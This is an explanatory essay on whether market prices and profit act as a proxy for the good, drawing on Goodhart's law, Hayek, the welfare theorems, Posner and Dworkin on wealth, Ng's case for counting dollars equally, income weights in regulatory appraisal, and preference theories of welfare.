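# Do markets replace judgements of the good with a proxy? Prices, competition and Goodhart's law

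## What does it mean to say that markets put a proxy in place of the good?

In a market, people trade goods and services at prices they can accept or refuse. In a market economy, shoppers choose whether to buy a box of breakfast cereal, makers compare what they earn with what they spend, and investors move money towards the firms they expect to earn more. Together these decisions determine what gets made, how much of it, and for whom. No official decides how many kinds of cereal a country should have or how much sugar should go into them.

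Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how well market outcomes match what people would decide if they asked directly what is worth having. The good is whatever is worth having or doing on the right ethical theory, and people can have this dispute without first settling which theory that is. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something that matters but is hard to measure, as a school uses exam marks in place of learning. The claim about markets is that they use profit as a proxy for the good. Suppose a firm can make either of two products, one better for people and the other more profitable. A firm that competes for profit makes the more profitable one, unless a law, a custom or somebody's scruples prevent it. Where profit and the good rank the options alike, the proxy does no harm and saves a great deal of deliberation. So the disagreement is about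 how often the two rankings differ, and by how much.

### From the breakfast table to the share price

Several quantities, including profit, lie between what is good for the person who eats a bowl of cereal and the share price of the company that made it. Each is a proxy for the one before it.

1. What the eater would want if well informed stands in for what is good for the eater. A person can know all the facts about sugar and fibre and still want a breakfast that does them no good.
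2. What the eater chooses stands in for what the eater would want if well informed. Shoppers hurry, follow habit and believe the front of the box.
3. What the eater will pay stands in for what the eater chooses. A poor parent who badly wants the better cereal may offer less for it than a rich one who hardly cares.
4. The maker's profit stands in for what eaters will pay. A maker can earn more from the same buyers by thinning the recipe in ways they do not notice, or by leaving a cost with people downstream of the factory.
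5. The maker's share price stands in for its profit. Investors pay for the profits they expect, and managers can raise expectations for a while without raising profits.

Economists call a preference a revealed preference when they infer it from a purchase, and not from what the buyer says or would think on reflection. Their term for the most money a person would give up to get something is willingness to pay, which depends on income as well as desire. They call the cost to the people downstream an externality, because it falls outside the transaction and so is missing from the price. Some philosophers would drop the first link, because they think that getting what one would want with full information is the same as what is good for a person.

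Small gaps add up along a chain like this. Suppose each quantity correlates with the next at 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science, and the errors are independent. Across five links, the correlation between the two ends is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Real errors may not be independent, and some may cancel, so this figure only illustrates how the two ends of a chain can be rather loosely correlated even when each link is strong.

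### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is about what happens when people try to raise a proxy such as profit, while everything so far could be true of a cereal market in which nobody tried very hard. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England in the 1970s, told the law's history in a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they targeted a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns tended to be in the measures the banks had targeted.

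At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law and named it after himself. It said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and says it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more theoretical argument from the same period that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes. Goodhart thinks his law is slightly broader because it also covers the authorities, who want to be seen to hit the targets they set and may ignore it when somebody fiddles the figures.

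Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar conclusion, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably has the better claim to priority. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a numerical indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This last claim goes beyond Goodhart's, because it is about damage to the process being measured as well as to the indicator. A central bank is left with a useless indicator when a correlation breaks down, but a school may teach worse because of the test.

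Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from her 1997 critique of the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier than either original but less careful, because it leaves out Goodhart's "tend to". A measure can get worse under pressure and still be well worth having.

None of the three was writing about markets in general, and the fit is imperfect because the central banks chose their target, whereas nobody chose profit as the target for the cereal industry. But markets create a similar pressure, since thousands of firms search for ways to earn more and those that search badly tend to close. Optimisation pressure is the general term for how hard a person, a firm or any other process searches for higher values of a measure. It can exist even if nobody has set the measure as a goal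 for the whole system.

### Four ways to lose the connection

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M, and so selects states of the world in which M is high. Two of their four mechanisms require only this selection, while the other two arise when somebody acts on the system. Manheim and Garrabrant do not apply the scheme to markets, so the market examples below are illustrations.

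*Regressional.* A supermarket chain wants to stock good cereals and ranks the candidates by sales. Sales depend on quality, and also on luck, packaging and shelf height:

M = G + noise

The best-selling cereals are probably both better and luckier than average. If quality and luck are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a cereal whose sales are two units above the mean has an expected quality only one unit above the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four forms of Goodhart's law, since any inexact metric produces it. It is also the mildest, because the chain still does better choosing cereals by sales than choosing at random, even if the best sellers are less good than it expected.

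In the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, profit tracks the good over the range people have observed, but the search for profit leads outside that range. Among ordinary competing cereal makers, a slightly higher profit margin may well indicate a better recipe or a better-run factory. A margin five times the industry norm more likely indicates that the rivals have gone. The relationship can also fail without any change of regime if the original model was too crude. A maker might test small increases in sugar, find that buyers like each one and that health hardly changes, and then extrapolate to a recipe far sweeter than any it tested.

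In the causal form of Goodhart's law, someone changes a proxy without changing the good it is correlated with. Good oats make a cereal both more expensive and tastier, so price and quality go together. But raising the price of a poor cereal doesn't improve it, and a maker who sincerely expects it to has mistaken a correlation for a cause. If enough makers raise prices this way, shoppers can no longer use price as a sign of quality.

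In the *adversarial* case, someone with other aims knows which metric is in use. Shoppers look for the word "wholegrain", so makers print it in large letters on a box that contains a little wholegrain and a lot of syrup. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law under this heading, along with cases in which an incentive creates the opponent. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its staff strong incentives to sell customers more products, and they responded by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge.

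The four forms of Goodhart's law often occur together, but it matters which is at work because they need different remedies. A supermarket can use statistics to allow for regressional error, but statistics will not help much against a rival who knows the same methods.

### Regulator, proxy and agents

The Wells Fargo case is one of many that John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, try to explain with a single account. Their title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats and then, when the corpses piled up, for rats' tails. People handed in thousands of tails, but there were also reports of live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats.

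The account has three parts. A regulator is anything with an apparent goal that gives feedback to others. In Hanoi it was the colonial government, which wanted fewer rats. A proxy is the output that the regulator uses to approximate its goal, here the count of tails. Agents are the people or things that the feedback affects, here the people bringing in tails. John and colleagues argue that regulators can rarely do without proxies, because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what agents do, and need some way to rank their options. The objection that markets use a proxy is therefore incomplete without an alternative, which will usually have a proxy of its own.

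On their account, there is pressure towards proxy failure, where the proxy diverges from the goal, when agents gain or lose by the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising it that do not serve the goal. Cereal meets both conditions. Shops drop the boxes that do not sell, and a maker can do things that help the eater without raising sales (adding a vitamin that nobody notices), things that raise sales without helping the eater (putting a cartoon tiger on the box), and things that do both (using fresher grain). Feedback on sales pushes makers to shift effort from the vitamin to the tiger, especially because actions that serve only the proxy are often cheaper. Nobody has to intend this, since the cereals on sale would change in the same direction if makers varied their recipes at random and shops kept whatever sold.

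John and colleagues say that pressure on a proxy need not make it fail, because bankruptcy limits how far a firm's internal measures can stray from profit. If a sales department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls, and they respond with short and useless ones, revenue falls and someone notices. They contrast this with a story, which they call apocryphal, of a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners counted nails and one enormous nail when planners weighed them. A company that sells nails has to find people who want them. This is a serious point in favour of markets, but it protects only the link between the firm's internal targets and its profit. The link between profit and the eater's good needs a separate defence, and they call the assumption that it holds automatically "clearly problematic".

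When they apply the scheme to a whole economy, they list the market as regulator, companies as agents, profit and GDP as proxies, and prosperity and wellbeing as the goal. The goal is the contestable entry, because a colonial government had a goal before it offered a bounty, but it is much less obvious that a market has one. Whether something counts as a proxy failure can depend on whose goal the analyst picks, as their own example of artificial sweetener shows. Sweetness evolved as a rough guide to energy in food, and aspartame triggers the same receptors with hardly any calories. That is a proxy failure if the goal is the evolutionary function of taste, but not if it is the aim of a dieter who wants sweetness without the energy.

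The account is also less well established than its range of examples suggests. John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested whether complexity makes divergence more likely. They also say they do not know what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like, although theorems exist for particular models of proxy optimisation.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who object that markets replace the good with a proxy may mean any of three things, and they often present an argument for one as though it established the others.

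The measurement claim is that prices measure value badly. The poor parent outbid for the better cereal and the polluted river are both evidence for it. Prices could measure value badly even in a market where nobody pursued profit hard, and the mismeasurement need not get worse over time. In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues call this open proxy failure, meaning that the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it. The natural response is to fix the measure and keep using it. A tax on pollution, for example, adds the missing cost to the price, so firms can pursue profit as hard as before with less damage.

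The pressure claim is that prices and profits become worse measures when people pursue them. Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure, which John and colleagues call closed proxy failure. Evidence for it has to show that the tie between profit and benefit loosens as firms search harder or for longer, so observing a bad cereal at one point in time is not enough. This failure may also call for the opposite remedy, relying less on the measure, because relying on it more adds to the problem. Economists who model pay inside firms have repeatedly found that when workers can distort a performance measure, the employer should tie rewards less strongly to it, which helps explain why so many people receive a fixed wage.

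The judgement claim is that people stop judging for themselves. A parent who used to ask whether a cereal was a decent breakfast now asks only whether it is a bestseller or a bargain. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term value capture for cases where people let a simplified outside measure replace their own richer values. Sociologists have an older term, goal displacement, for when organisations come to pursue the measure for its own sake. John and colleagues point out that researchers complain so loudly about publication metrics that the metrics cannot have displaced the goal completely. Similarly, sales rankings have not completely replaced the judgement of a shopper who calls the bestselling cereal junk.

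Any combination of these claims can be true. Prices might be a poor but steady measure of value while shoppers keep their own opinions about what is worth buying. Or prices might track value so well that people stop asking what is worth buying, and then nobody could tell if prices later stopped tracking value.

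## What does a market price measure, and whose wants does it count?

Anyone who complains that prices measure value badly is comparing them with some other way of finding out what people want and what it would cost to supply it. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist at the London School of Economics, thought that the advocates of central planning had skipped this comparison. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no one mind ever knows every resource, technique and preference in an economy, because millions of people each hold a little of that knowledge and much of it is of a kind that experts cannot collect. If one mind did know it all, deciding what to make would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already worked out how to solve.

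Hayek thought that knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" was as useful to society as science. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Hayek thought no central office could receive this knowledge in statistical form. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a good decision often depends on those differences.

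Hayek wanted the person on the spot to decide, and he argued that prices supply most of what that person needs to know about the rest of the economy. In his example, a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, so firms that never bought tin also adjust. Hardly any of these firms know, or need to know, why tin became scarcer. Hayek was impressed that so many people move in the right direction while knowing so little, but he did not claim that the adjustments are perfect, and he said that the system works less well as prices become more rigid.

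Soviet windscreen wipers show what can happen without such prices. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay comparing market economies with AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong, retells an observation by an American professor who travelled in the Soviet Union in 1989. He could pick out foreigners' cars because they still had wipers. People soon stole these, because they could hardly buy wipers. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the open road in the USSR* had already advised visiting motorists to bring spares. Soviet factories could make wiper blades, but planners had to decide how many. A planner might estimate from population figures how many cars or refrigerators to order, but would struggle to predict how many blades will snap next winter, or to decide how much rubber and labour should go into blades when people also want bread and jeans. In a market nobody has to forecast this,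 because when blades break, drivers buy more of them, the price rises and makers produce more.

The example mixes two faults, because the essay blames the planners' incentives as well as their information, and a shortage alone cannot show which mattered more. Hayek's argument is only about information. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains that he thought planners with perfect incentives would still not know enough to plan efficiently. In 1945 he quoted Trotsky, himself a communist, as saying that "economic accounting is unthinkable without market relations".

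### What the first welfare theorem promises

The best-known formal defence of prices came from mathematical economics, which Hayek distrusted. It is the first welfare theorem, that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, each buyer and seller takes prices as given, and supply equals demand in every market. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

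The proof is short. Suppose that some other feasible outcome were better for one person and no worse for anybody else.

1. The person who would gain cannot have been able to afford the better bundle of goods at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it.
2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, they could have bought it with money to spare and spent the rest on something they wanted.
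3. Added together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones at the equilibrium prices.
4. But firms were already maximising profit at those prices, so no feasible plan of production yields goods worth more in total. The supposed improvement is impossible.

Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, list assumptions that suffice for the theorem. People are fully rational and do not behave strategically. Trading costs nothing, both sides of a deal have the same relevant information, and nobody faces risks with unknowable probabilities. There is a market for every asset in every possible state of the world. Preferences and production are convex, which means roughly that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that factories gain no advantage from size. (The proof above does not use convexity; economists use it to show that an equilibrium exists.)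 Glick and Lozada call these assumptions unrealistic, and nobody seriously disputes that. The theorem is still useful as a checklist, because each false assumption points to a particular way prices can go wrong.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard even where every assumption holds. Ng (2016), in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, considers two people and a fixed stock of one good. Any division that wastes nothing is Pareto efficient, including one in which one person takes everything and the other starves. Throwing away a little and splitting the rest evenly is inefficient, but Ng thinks it may well be better than letting one person starve.

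The second welfare theorem is a partial answer. Given convexity, any Pareto-efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if a government first redistributes what people own. Someone who objects to the starvation can therefore change who owns what without interfering with prices. But the theorem requires transfers that people cannot influence by changing their behaviour, and people can reduce their income tax by working less. In both theorems, "better off" means only getting more of what one prefers, which may not be good for a person.

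### Water, diamonds and the last unit

Adam Smith pointed out in 1776 that hardly anything is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has very little use and can be exchanged for a great deal. This is because a competitive price equals a good's marginal value, which is the value of one more unit, rather than its total value. People buy water until another litre is worth no more to them than it costs, so the price matches the value of the least important use they make of it.

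A household that uses 300 litres of water a day might be willing to pay $100 for the first 10 litres, for drinking and cooking, $9 for the next 90, for washing, and $1 for the last 200, for the garden. Each litre for the garden is then worth half a cent to the household. If that is also the price, the household pays $1.50 a day for water that is worth $110 to it. Someone who buys a diamond for $5,000 might have paid $5,200 at most. The diamond's price is a million times that of a litre of water, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to supply one more diamond or one more litre, but it doesn't show which of the two goods people could less easily do without.

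Hayek's own claim had this limit, since he wrote that a planner who already had the right index of value for each resource could rely on the indices alone "in any small change". Closing a reservoir is a large change, and judging it requires the whole $110. Economists call the $108.50 that the household gains beyond its bill the consumer surplus. None of it reaches the water company, so a firm's profit can be a poor guide to how much good its product does, even when its price is perfectly accurate. A company that sells a vital good in a crowded market may make almost no profit on it.

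### Costs and wants that have no price

A price can be wrong about the marginal unit too, most obviously when there is an externality. Suppose a box of cereal costs $3 to make and sells for $3, but waste from the factory does 50 cents of damage per box to a fishery downstream. A shopper who values the box at $3.20 buys it, although its total cost, including the damage, is $3.50. The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed correcting such prices with a tax equal to the damage, here 50 cents a box. The shopper then doesn't buy the box, and the maker has a reason to clean up if it can do so for less than the tax. The same reasoning supports a subsidy for activities that benefit outsiders.

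A corrective tax brings back some of the difficulty that prices were supposed to remove. No market sets the price of harm to the fishery, so an official has to estimate the 50 cents with only part of the relevant knowledge. Another economist, Ronald Coase, pointed out that the fishery and the factory could sometimes reach a bargain themselves, but bargaining is easy only when few people are involved. A reader who commented on *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* supported such taxes and subsidies in principle, but thought that a government that tried to price every effect on outsiders would end up too close to central planning, because almost every transaction has some. The reader's example was tariffs, which economists can justify in narrow cases but politicians use far more widely.

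Market power creates a different gap. If 100 patients value a treatment at $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and each treatment costs $20 to provide, competing clinics would charge about $20 and treat about 80 patients. A single clinic would make the most profit by charging about $60 and treating only about 40. About 40 people who value the treatment at more than its cost would then go without. The $60 price still measures what the last buyer will pay, but it is no longer close to the cost of treating one more person.

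Some wants never reach a market. People who are not yet born cannot bid for a stable climate. Residents who would each pay a little for street lighting may pay nothing, because they can use the light whether or not they pay. Animals cannot bid for their habitats, though Ng thinks it reasonable to regard those habitats as the animals' wealth. These wants have no price, not even a distorted one that could be corrected, so a firm that follows prices will not respond to them.

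### One dose of medicine and two buyers

Differences in income can keep prices from reflecting how much people want something, even in a competitive market with no pollution and no missing markets. Suppose a seller has one dose of a medicine and two people want it. One has $10,000 and the other has $100,000. Each person's utility from money equals the natural logarithm of the amount they have, so losing 1% of it hurts equally at any level of wealth. The dose would add 0.02 units of utility for the poorer person and 0.005 for the richer one.

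Each will pay up to the price *p* at which the loss of money exactly cancels the gain from the dose. For someone with money *m* and a gain of *v*:

ln(m) − ln(m − p) = v, so p = m(1 − e^(−v))

| | Money | Gain from the dose | Will pay up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer buyer | $10,000 | 0.02 | $198 |
| Richer buyer | $100,000 | 0.005 | $499 |

At any price between $198 and $499, the richer buyer gets the dose, though it benefits them only a quarter as much as it would the poorer buyer. For small gains, the formula is close to *p* = *mv*, where willingness to pay (*p*) is roughly the buyer's money (*m*) multiplied by the strength of the want (*v*). Because the richer buyer has ten times as much money, they would get the dose even if they gained only a tenth as much from it as the poorer buyer would.

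The example assumes that one person's gain in utility can be compared with another's, which some economists deny. If they are right, nobody can say whether the dose went to the right person, and the higher bid does not show that the bidder wanted it more.

Now suppose the poorer person already owns the dose. They would sell it for anything over $202, and the richer person will pay up to $499. If they settle on $300, the richer person still ends up with the dose, but the poorer person gains about 0.03 units of utility from the money, which is more than the dose would have given them. So it may be a mistake to conclude that the dose should have gone to the poorer person. They lacked $300, and the dispute over income and prices is largely about whether anyone will give it to them.

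### Posner and Dworkin on wealth as a value

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, measured value by willingness to pay. In *Utilitarianism, economics and legal theory*, Posner (1979) proposed that judges should decide cases so as to maximise society's wealth, by which he meant the sum of what people would pay for things or, if they already own them, would accept to part with them. He accepted that, by this measure, a destitute person who longs for something but can pay nothing for it does not value it.

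According to Ng, Posner preferred wealth to utility for three main reasons. Utility is hard to measure, whereas a court can reasonably guess what something would sell for. Utilitarians cannot easily say whose happiness counts, and may have to include that of sheep. Adding up happiness can in principle justify monstrous acts, such as the undetected murder of a malicious and unhappy grandfather. Posner also thought it odd for a moral theory to favour people who enjoy consuming over people who produce. He saw it as a merit of his principle that a person generally has to supply something others will pay for to become wealthy in a market.

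Ng does not find these reasons convincing. The difficulty of measuring utility makes utilitarianism hard to practise, but it doesn't make it false, and a wealth maximiser also has to decide whether foreigners count. The monstrous cases mostly leave out indirect effects, such as what would happen to a society that tolerated murder. Maximising total wealth could also have monstrous results, such as one person in a million being immensely rich while everybody else starves.

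A society's measured wealth also depends on who owns its goods. Ng imagines a society with 100 units of one good, X, and 100 of another, Y. Jay thinks one X is worth two Y, and Kay thinks one Y is worth two X. If Jay owns everything, the society's wealth measured in X is 150. If Kay owns everything, it is 300. A judge who wants to maximise wealth therefore needs to know who is rich before measuring it. Ng thinks the problem is minor for small decisions in a large economy, since they barely change relative prices.

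Posner's principle, unlike Pareto efficiency, allows some people to lose. He equated it with a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't actually have to pay. Glick and Lozada argue that scholars of law and economics needed some such test because every lawsuit has a loser, so judges can't use Pareto efficiency to decide cases. They also tie the movement to conservative funders and a campaign against regulation, but that criticism concerns motives and doesn't settle whether the test is sound.

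The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), attacked the idea that a society is better for having more wealth by Posner's measure. In his example, Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensation and gives it to Amartya. Society is now a dollar wealthier by Posner's measure, but Dworkin thought it was plainly no better in any respect. In a harsher version, Derek is poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only because he needs money for medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The transfer sharply reduces utility but still adds a dollar of wealth. Similarly, in the example of the two medicine buyers, an official who seized the dose from a poorer owner and gave it to the richer person would add nearly $300 to society's wealth.

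When Derek sells the book he ends up with at least $2, and whether the sale is an improvement depends on that payment. This answers a defender of Posner who might say that a voluntary sale would have moved the book anyway. Posner argued elsewhere that people can consent in advance to rules under which they may later lose, much as the buyer of a lottery ticket accepts the chance of losing. Ng replies that many of the people harmed by such rules never consented to anything similar.

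Dworkin did not think that this ended the debate, because one can want judges to maximise wealth without believing that wealth is valuable in itself. Greater wealth might cause other good things. Or judges might use wealth as a surrogate target, on the theory that this would produce more utility, for example, than aiming at utility directly. This defence of wealth as a proxy is much more plausible than the claim that Dworkin's story was meant to refute, but it needs evidence that the surrogate stays close to the real target, which it fails to do in the cases of the medicine and the book.

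In his reply, *The Value of Wealth* (1980), Posner still described his principle as "an ethically attractive guide to social policy, especially in the common law context". By the mid-1980s he was calling it an incomplete guide, and he later weighed it against other considerations case by case.

### Ng's case for counting every dollar equally

Yew-Kwang Ng, a welfare economist and utilitarian, tries to complete the idea of wealth as a surrogate. He thinks happiness is the only thing valuable in itself, but he wants officials and judges to count a dollar the same whoever gets it when deciding particular issues, and to leave equality to taxes and benefits.

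Ng's example is city-centre parking. Many cities keep parking cheap and allocate spaces first come, first served, partly so that people on low incomes can park too. Drivers then circle the streets looking for a space, which wastes time and petrol and adds to the traffic. Ng would raise the charge until there were enough empty spaces, tax the rich more and give more to the poor. Sharing out each good equally would give him as much lipstick as Madonna, so he argues that a government that wants equality should equalise spending power and let people choose what to buy.

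Ng argues that cheap parking discourages work as much as a tax that achieves the same degree of equality, and also wastes petrol. People earn money for what it buys. If a higher salary no longer gets them a convenient parking space, the salary is worth less to them, just as if the tax on it had gone up. So the fact that taxes discourage work is not a reason to help the poor through cheap parking instead.

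He turned this into a theorem in 1984. Suppose a government has any combination of income taxes and wasteful but egalitarian rules. If it abolishes the rules and makes the taxes more progressive by just enough to leave each income group as well off as before, the reward for earning more does not change, so people work as much as they did. Removing the waste leaves the government with spare money, which it can use to make every income group better off.

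The same reasoning applies to the medicine. Suppose an official planned to give the dose to the poorer person for free. Ng would instead have the seller sell it to the richer person for $199, and have the government collect another $250 from the buyer and give it to the poorer person. The richer person then pays $449 for something worth $499 to them, the seller gets $199, and the poorer person gets $250 instead of a dose they would have given up for $202. All three are better off than under the official's plan.

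The argument depends on the $250, and Ng agrees that wealth maximisation is unacceptable without redistribution. Each judge or official may reasonably think that they can't control the tax system and should help the poor where they can. Ng replies that decades of such decisions produced so many inefficient rules that governments, from the 1970s on, made income tax less progressive to compensate. He presents this as probable but does not document it. If it is wrong, the official who helps the poor directly may be doing the best thing available.

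Income taxes also miss differences in need. Two people with the same salary may differ greatly in how ill they are, and a tax office that knows only their salaries cannot compensate the one who needed the medicine. Ng concedes that some people within an income group may lose, and claims only that the group's winners could compensate them. He also makes an exception for very large sums. A project that gives $10,000 each to 100 million people is better than one that gives a trillion dollars to a single person picked at random, although the totals are equal.

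Ng's argument is therefore a good reason to combine prices with a tax system that offsets their bias towards the rich, but it doesn't support using prices alone. Adopting his rule for parking without his rule for taxes would cost the poor money.

### Income weights in official practice

Governments face this choice whenever they compare the costs and benefits of a road or a safety rule. The alternative to Ng's approach is to weight each person's dollars by income:

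weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^ε

The exponent ε sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and it equals 1 for the logarithmic utility in the medicine example. With $10,000 as the reference income, the poorer buyer's $198 counts in full and the richer buyer's $499 counts as about $50, which restores the four-to-one ratio between their gains. Ng objects that a government that routinely weighted dollars this way would make high earnings less worthwhile, and so discourage work just as cheap parking does.

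The United States briefly allowed weights in the analysis of proposed regulations. Federal agencies carry out this analysis under Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In November 2023 the OMB replaced the 2003 version with one that gave agencies the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). McKenney explains in *Updating Circular A-4* that the weights reflect the familiar principle that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one.

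Not all the economists who reviewed the draft liked the idea. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, wanted the main estimate to use conventional market values, with separate figures showing how each group would fare, so that decision-makers could see both efficiency and distribution and weigh them for themselves. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the OMB kept its recommendations on weighting in the final text. The OMB withdrew the new Circular in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

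British practice has moved the other way. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, defines a proposal's social value to include justice, health, the environment and distributional effects. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new edition's firmer guidance to use distributional weights where relevant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes value for money under the new guidance as a balanced judgement that no single headline metric determines.

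The two governments can disagree about weights because officials can choose them when they carry out a cost-benefit analysis. Shops and customers don't choose weights when they trade, so every dollar in the market counts equally by default.

### Gross domestic product

The same is true of gross domestic product, or GDP. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, mostly at market prices, so it inherits what those prices measure and what they leave out. The household's water enters at $1.50 a day and not at $110. If a technical advance made water cheaper still, its contribution at current prices could fall while the household was better off. (Statisticians adjust for price changes when they compare years, but they still weight each good by its price.)

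GDP mostly leaves out the meals a parent cooks at home but includes the same meals in a restaurant. It doesn't deduct the damage to the fishery, and it counts a town's spending on filters to clean its river as output. A million dollars' worth of luxury watches adds as much to GDP as a million dollars' worth of medicine, whoever buys them. According to Ng, neither GDP nor wealth has intrinsic value, so neither can be a society's ultimate objective. GDP was designed to measure production, and most of these features are reasonable for that purpose. They become faults when a government treats growth in GDP as growth in welfare.

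## Is what people pay for a reliable guide to what is good for them?

Suppose a government corrected every fault in its prices by taxing polluters for exactly the damage they did, breaking up monopolies, and giving everyone the same income so that a higher bid generally meant a stronger preference. Prices would then measure people's preferences well. But they would measure what is good for people only if people prefer what is good for them, and smokers who wish they didn't smoke are one reason to doubt that.

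Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Fumagalli (2025) describes the main positions in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Some philosophers hold that people are well off when they are happy or in some other good state of mind. Others hold that certain things, such as health and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them. Economists often rely on the theory that people are well off when they get what they prefer.

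### Getting what one prefers

On the preference theory, a person's life goes better when what she wants happens, however she feels about it. If a mother wants her son to recover from an illness abroad, and he does, her life has gone better in that respect even if she never hears the news. The theory appeals to economists partly for practical reasons, because they can observe choices more easily than happiness. It also explains why a fishing rod benefits one person and not a neighbour who doesn't want to fish, and economists who accept it don't have to tell people what to want. If the theory were true in its simplest form, which counts whatever preferences people happen to have, a voluntary purchase would be close to proof that the buyer benefits.

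Few philosophers accept that simplest form, partly because people have false beliefs. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, imagines someone who has a drink without realising that the arsenic in it will kill her. She got what she preferred, but it was very bad for her. Addiction is harder to explain as a mistake about the facts. Hersch's smoker knows what cigarettes do and judges correctly that she would be better off without them, but keeps smoking.

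People also adapt to hardship. Someone who has been poor for decades may stop wanting what they cannot have, so that a very small improvement satisfies every preference they have left. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, described a beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who might each judge that life was going well. Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't solve the problem, because hardship can lower both their wants and their standards.

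Sen raised a different objection in his essay "Rational Fools" (1977), which distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you give money to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you are better off when the torture stops. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and give the money anyway, you act from commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them.

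In one of Sen's stories, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when the second takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. The second boy reasons like an economist who infers people's welfare from their choices. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, even though the large one would have been better for him.

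Much spending resembles the first boy's choice. People buy presents, give to charity and pay more for coffee from growers who get a fair price. Their payments show that they want these things, but not that they personally benefit from them. The purchases may still be good in some other way. In another of Hersch's examples, someone who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger ends up hungrier, but most people would say she did something good.

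### What people would prefer if they knew more

The usual solution is to count only informed preferences, those that people can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options. A more ambitious version counts the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. Fumagalli defends the first version but thinks the second is untenable. Critics of the second say that a person who knew everything would be so different from the actual person that the all-knowing person's wishes might have little to do with the actual person's good.

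The woman with the arsenic would refuse the drink if she knew what was in it. Information helps less in the other cases, because the smoker already has the facts, the labourer might learn a great deal and still want very little, and the woman who gave away her sandwich made no mistake. Fumagalli accepts that philosophers disagree about preferences concerning other people, but replies that supporters of the informed-preference theory can take different positions on such cases, and that every rival theory has disputed cases too.

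Another objection is that nobody can find these informed preferences. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have a consistent set of preferences behind their inconsistent choices. Fumagalli answers that the theory doesn't need to assume that they do, and points to a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with the setting, they leave the ranking open, unless they can show that the person misunderstood the options in one of the settings.

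Suppose a shopper will pay up to $3 for a cereal on the bottom shelf and up to $5 for the same cereal at eye level. By this method, the cereal is worth between $3 and $5 to her. She gains by buying it at $2, but at $4 the method can't determine whether she gains.

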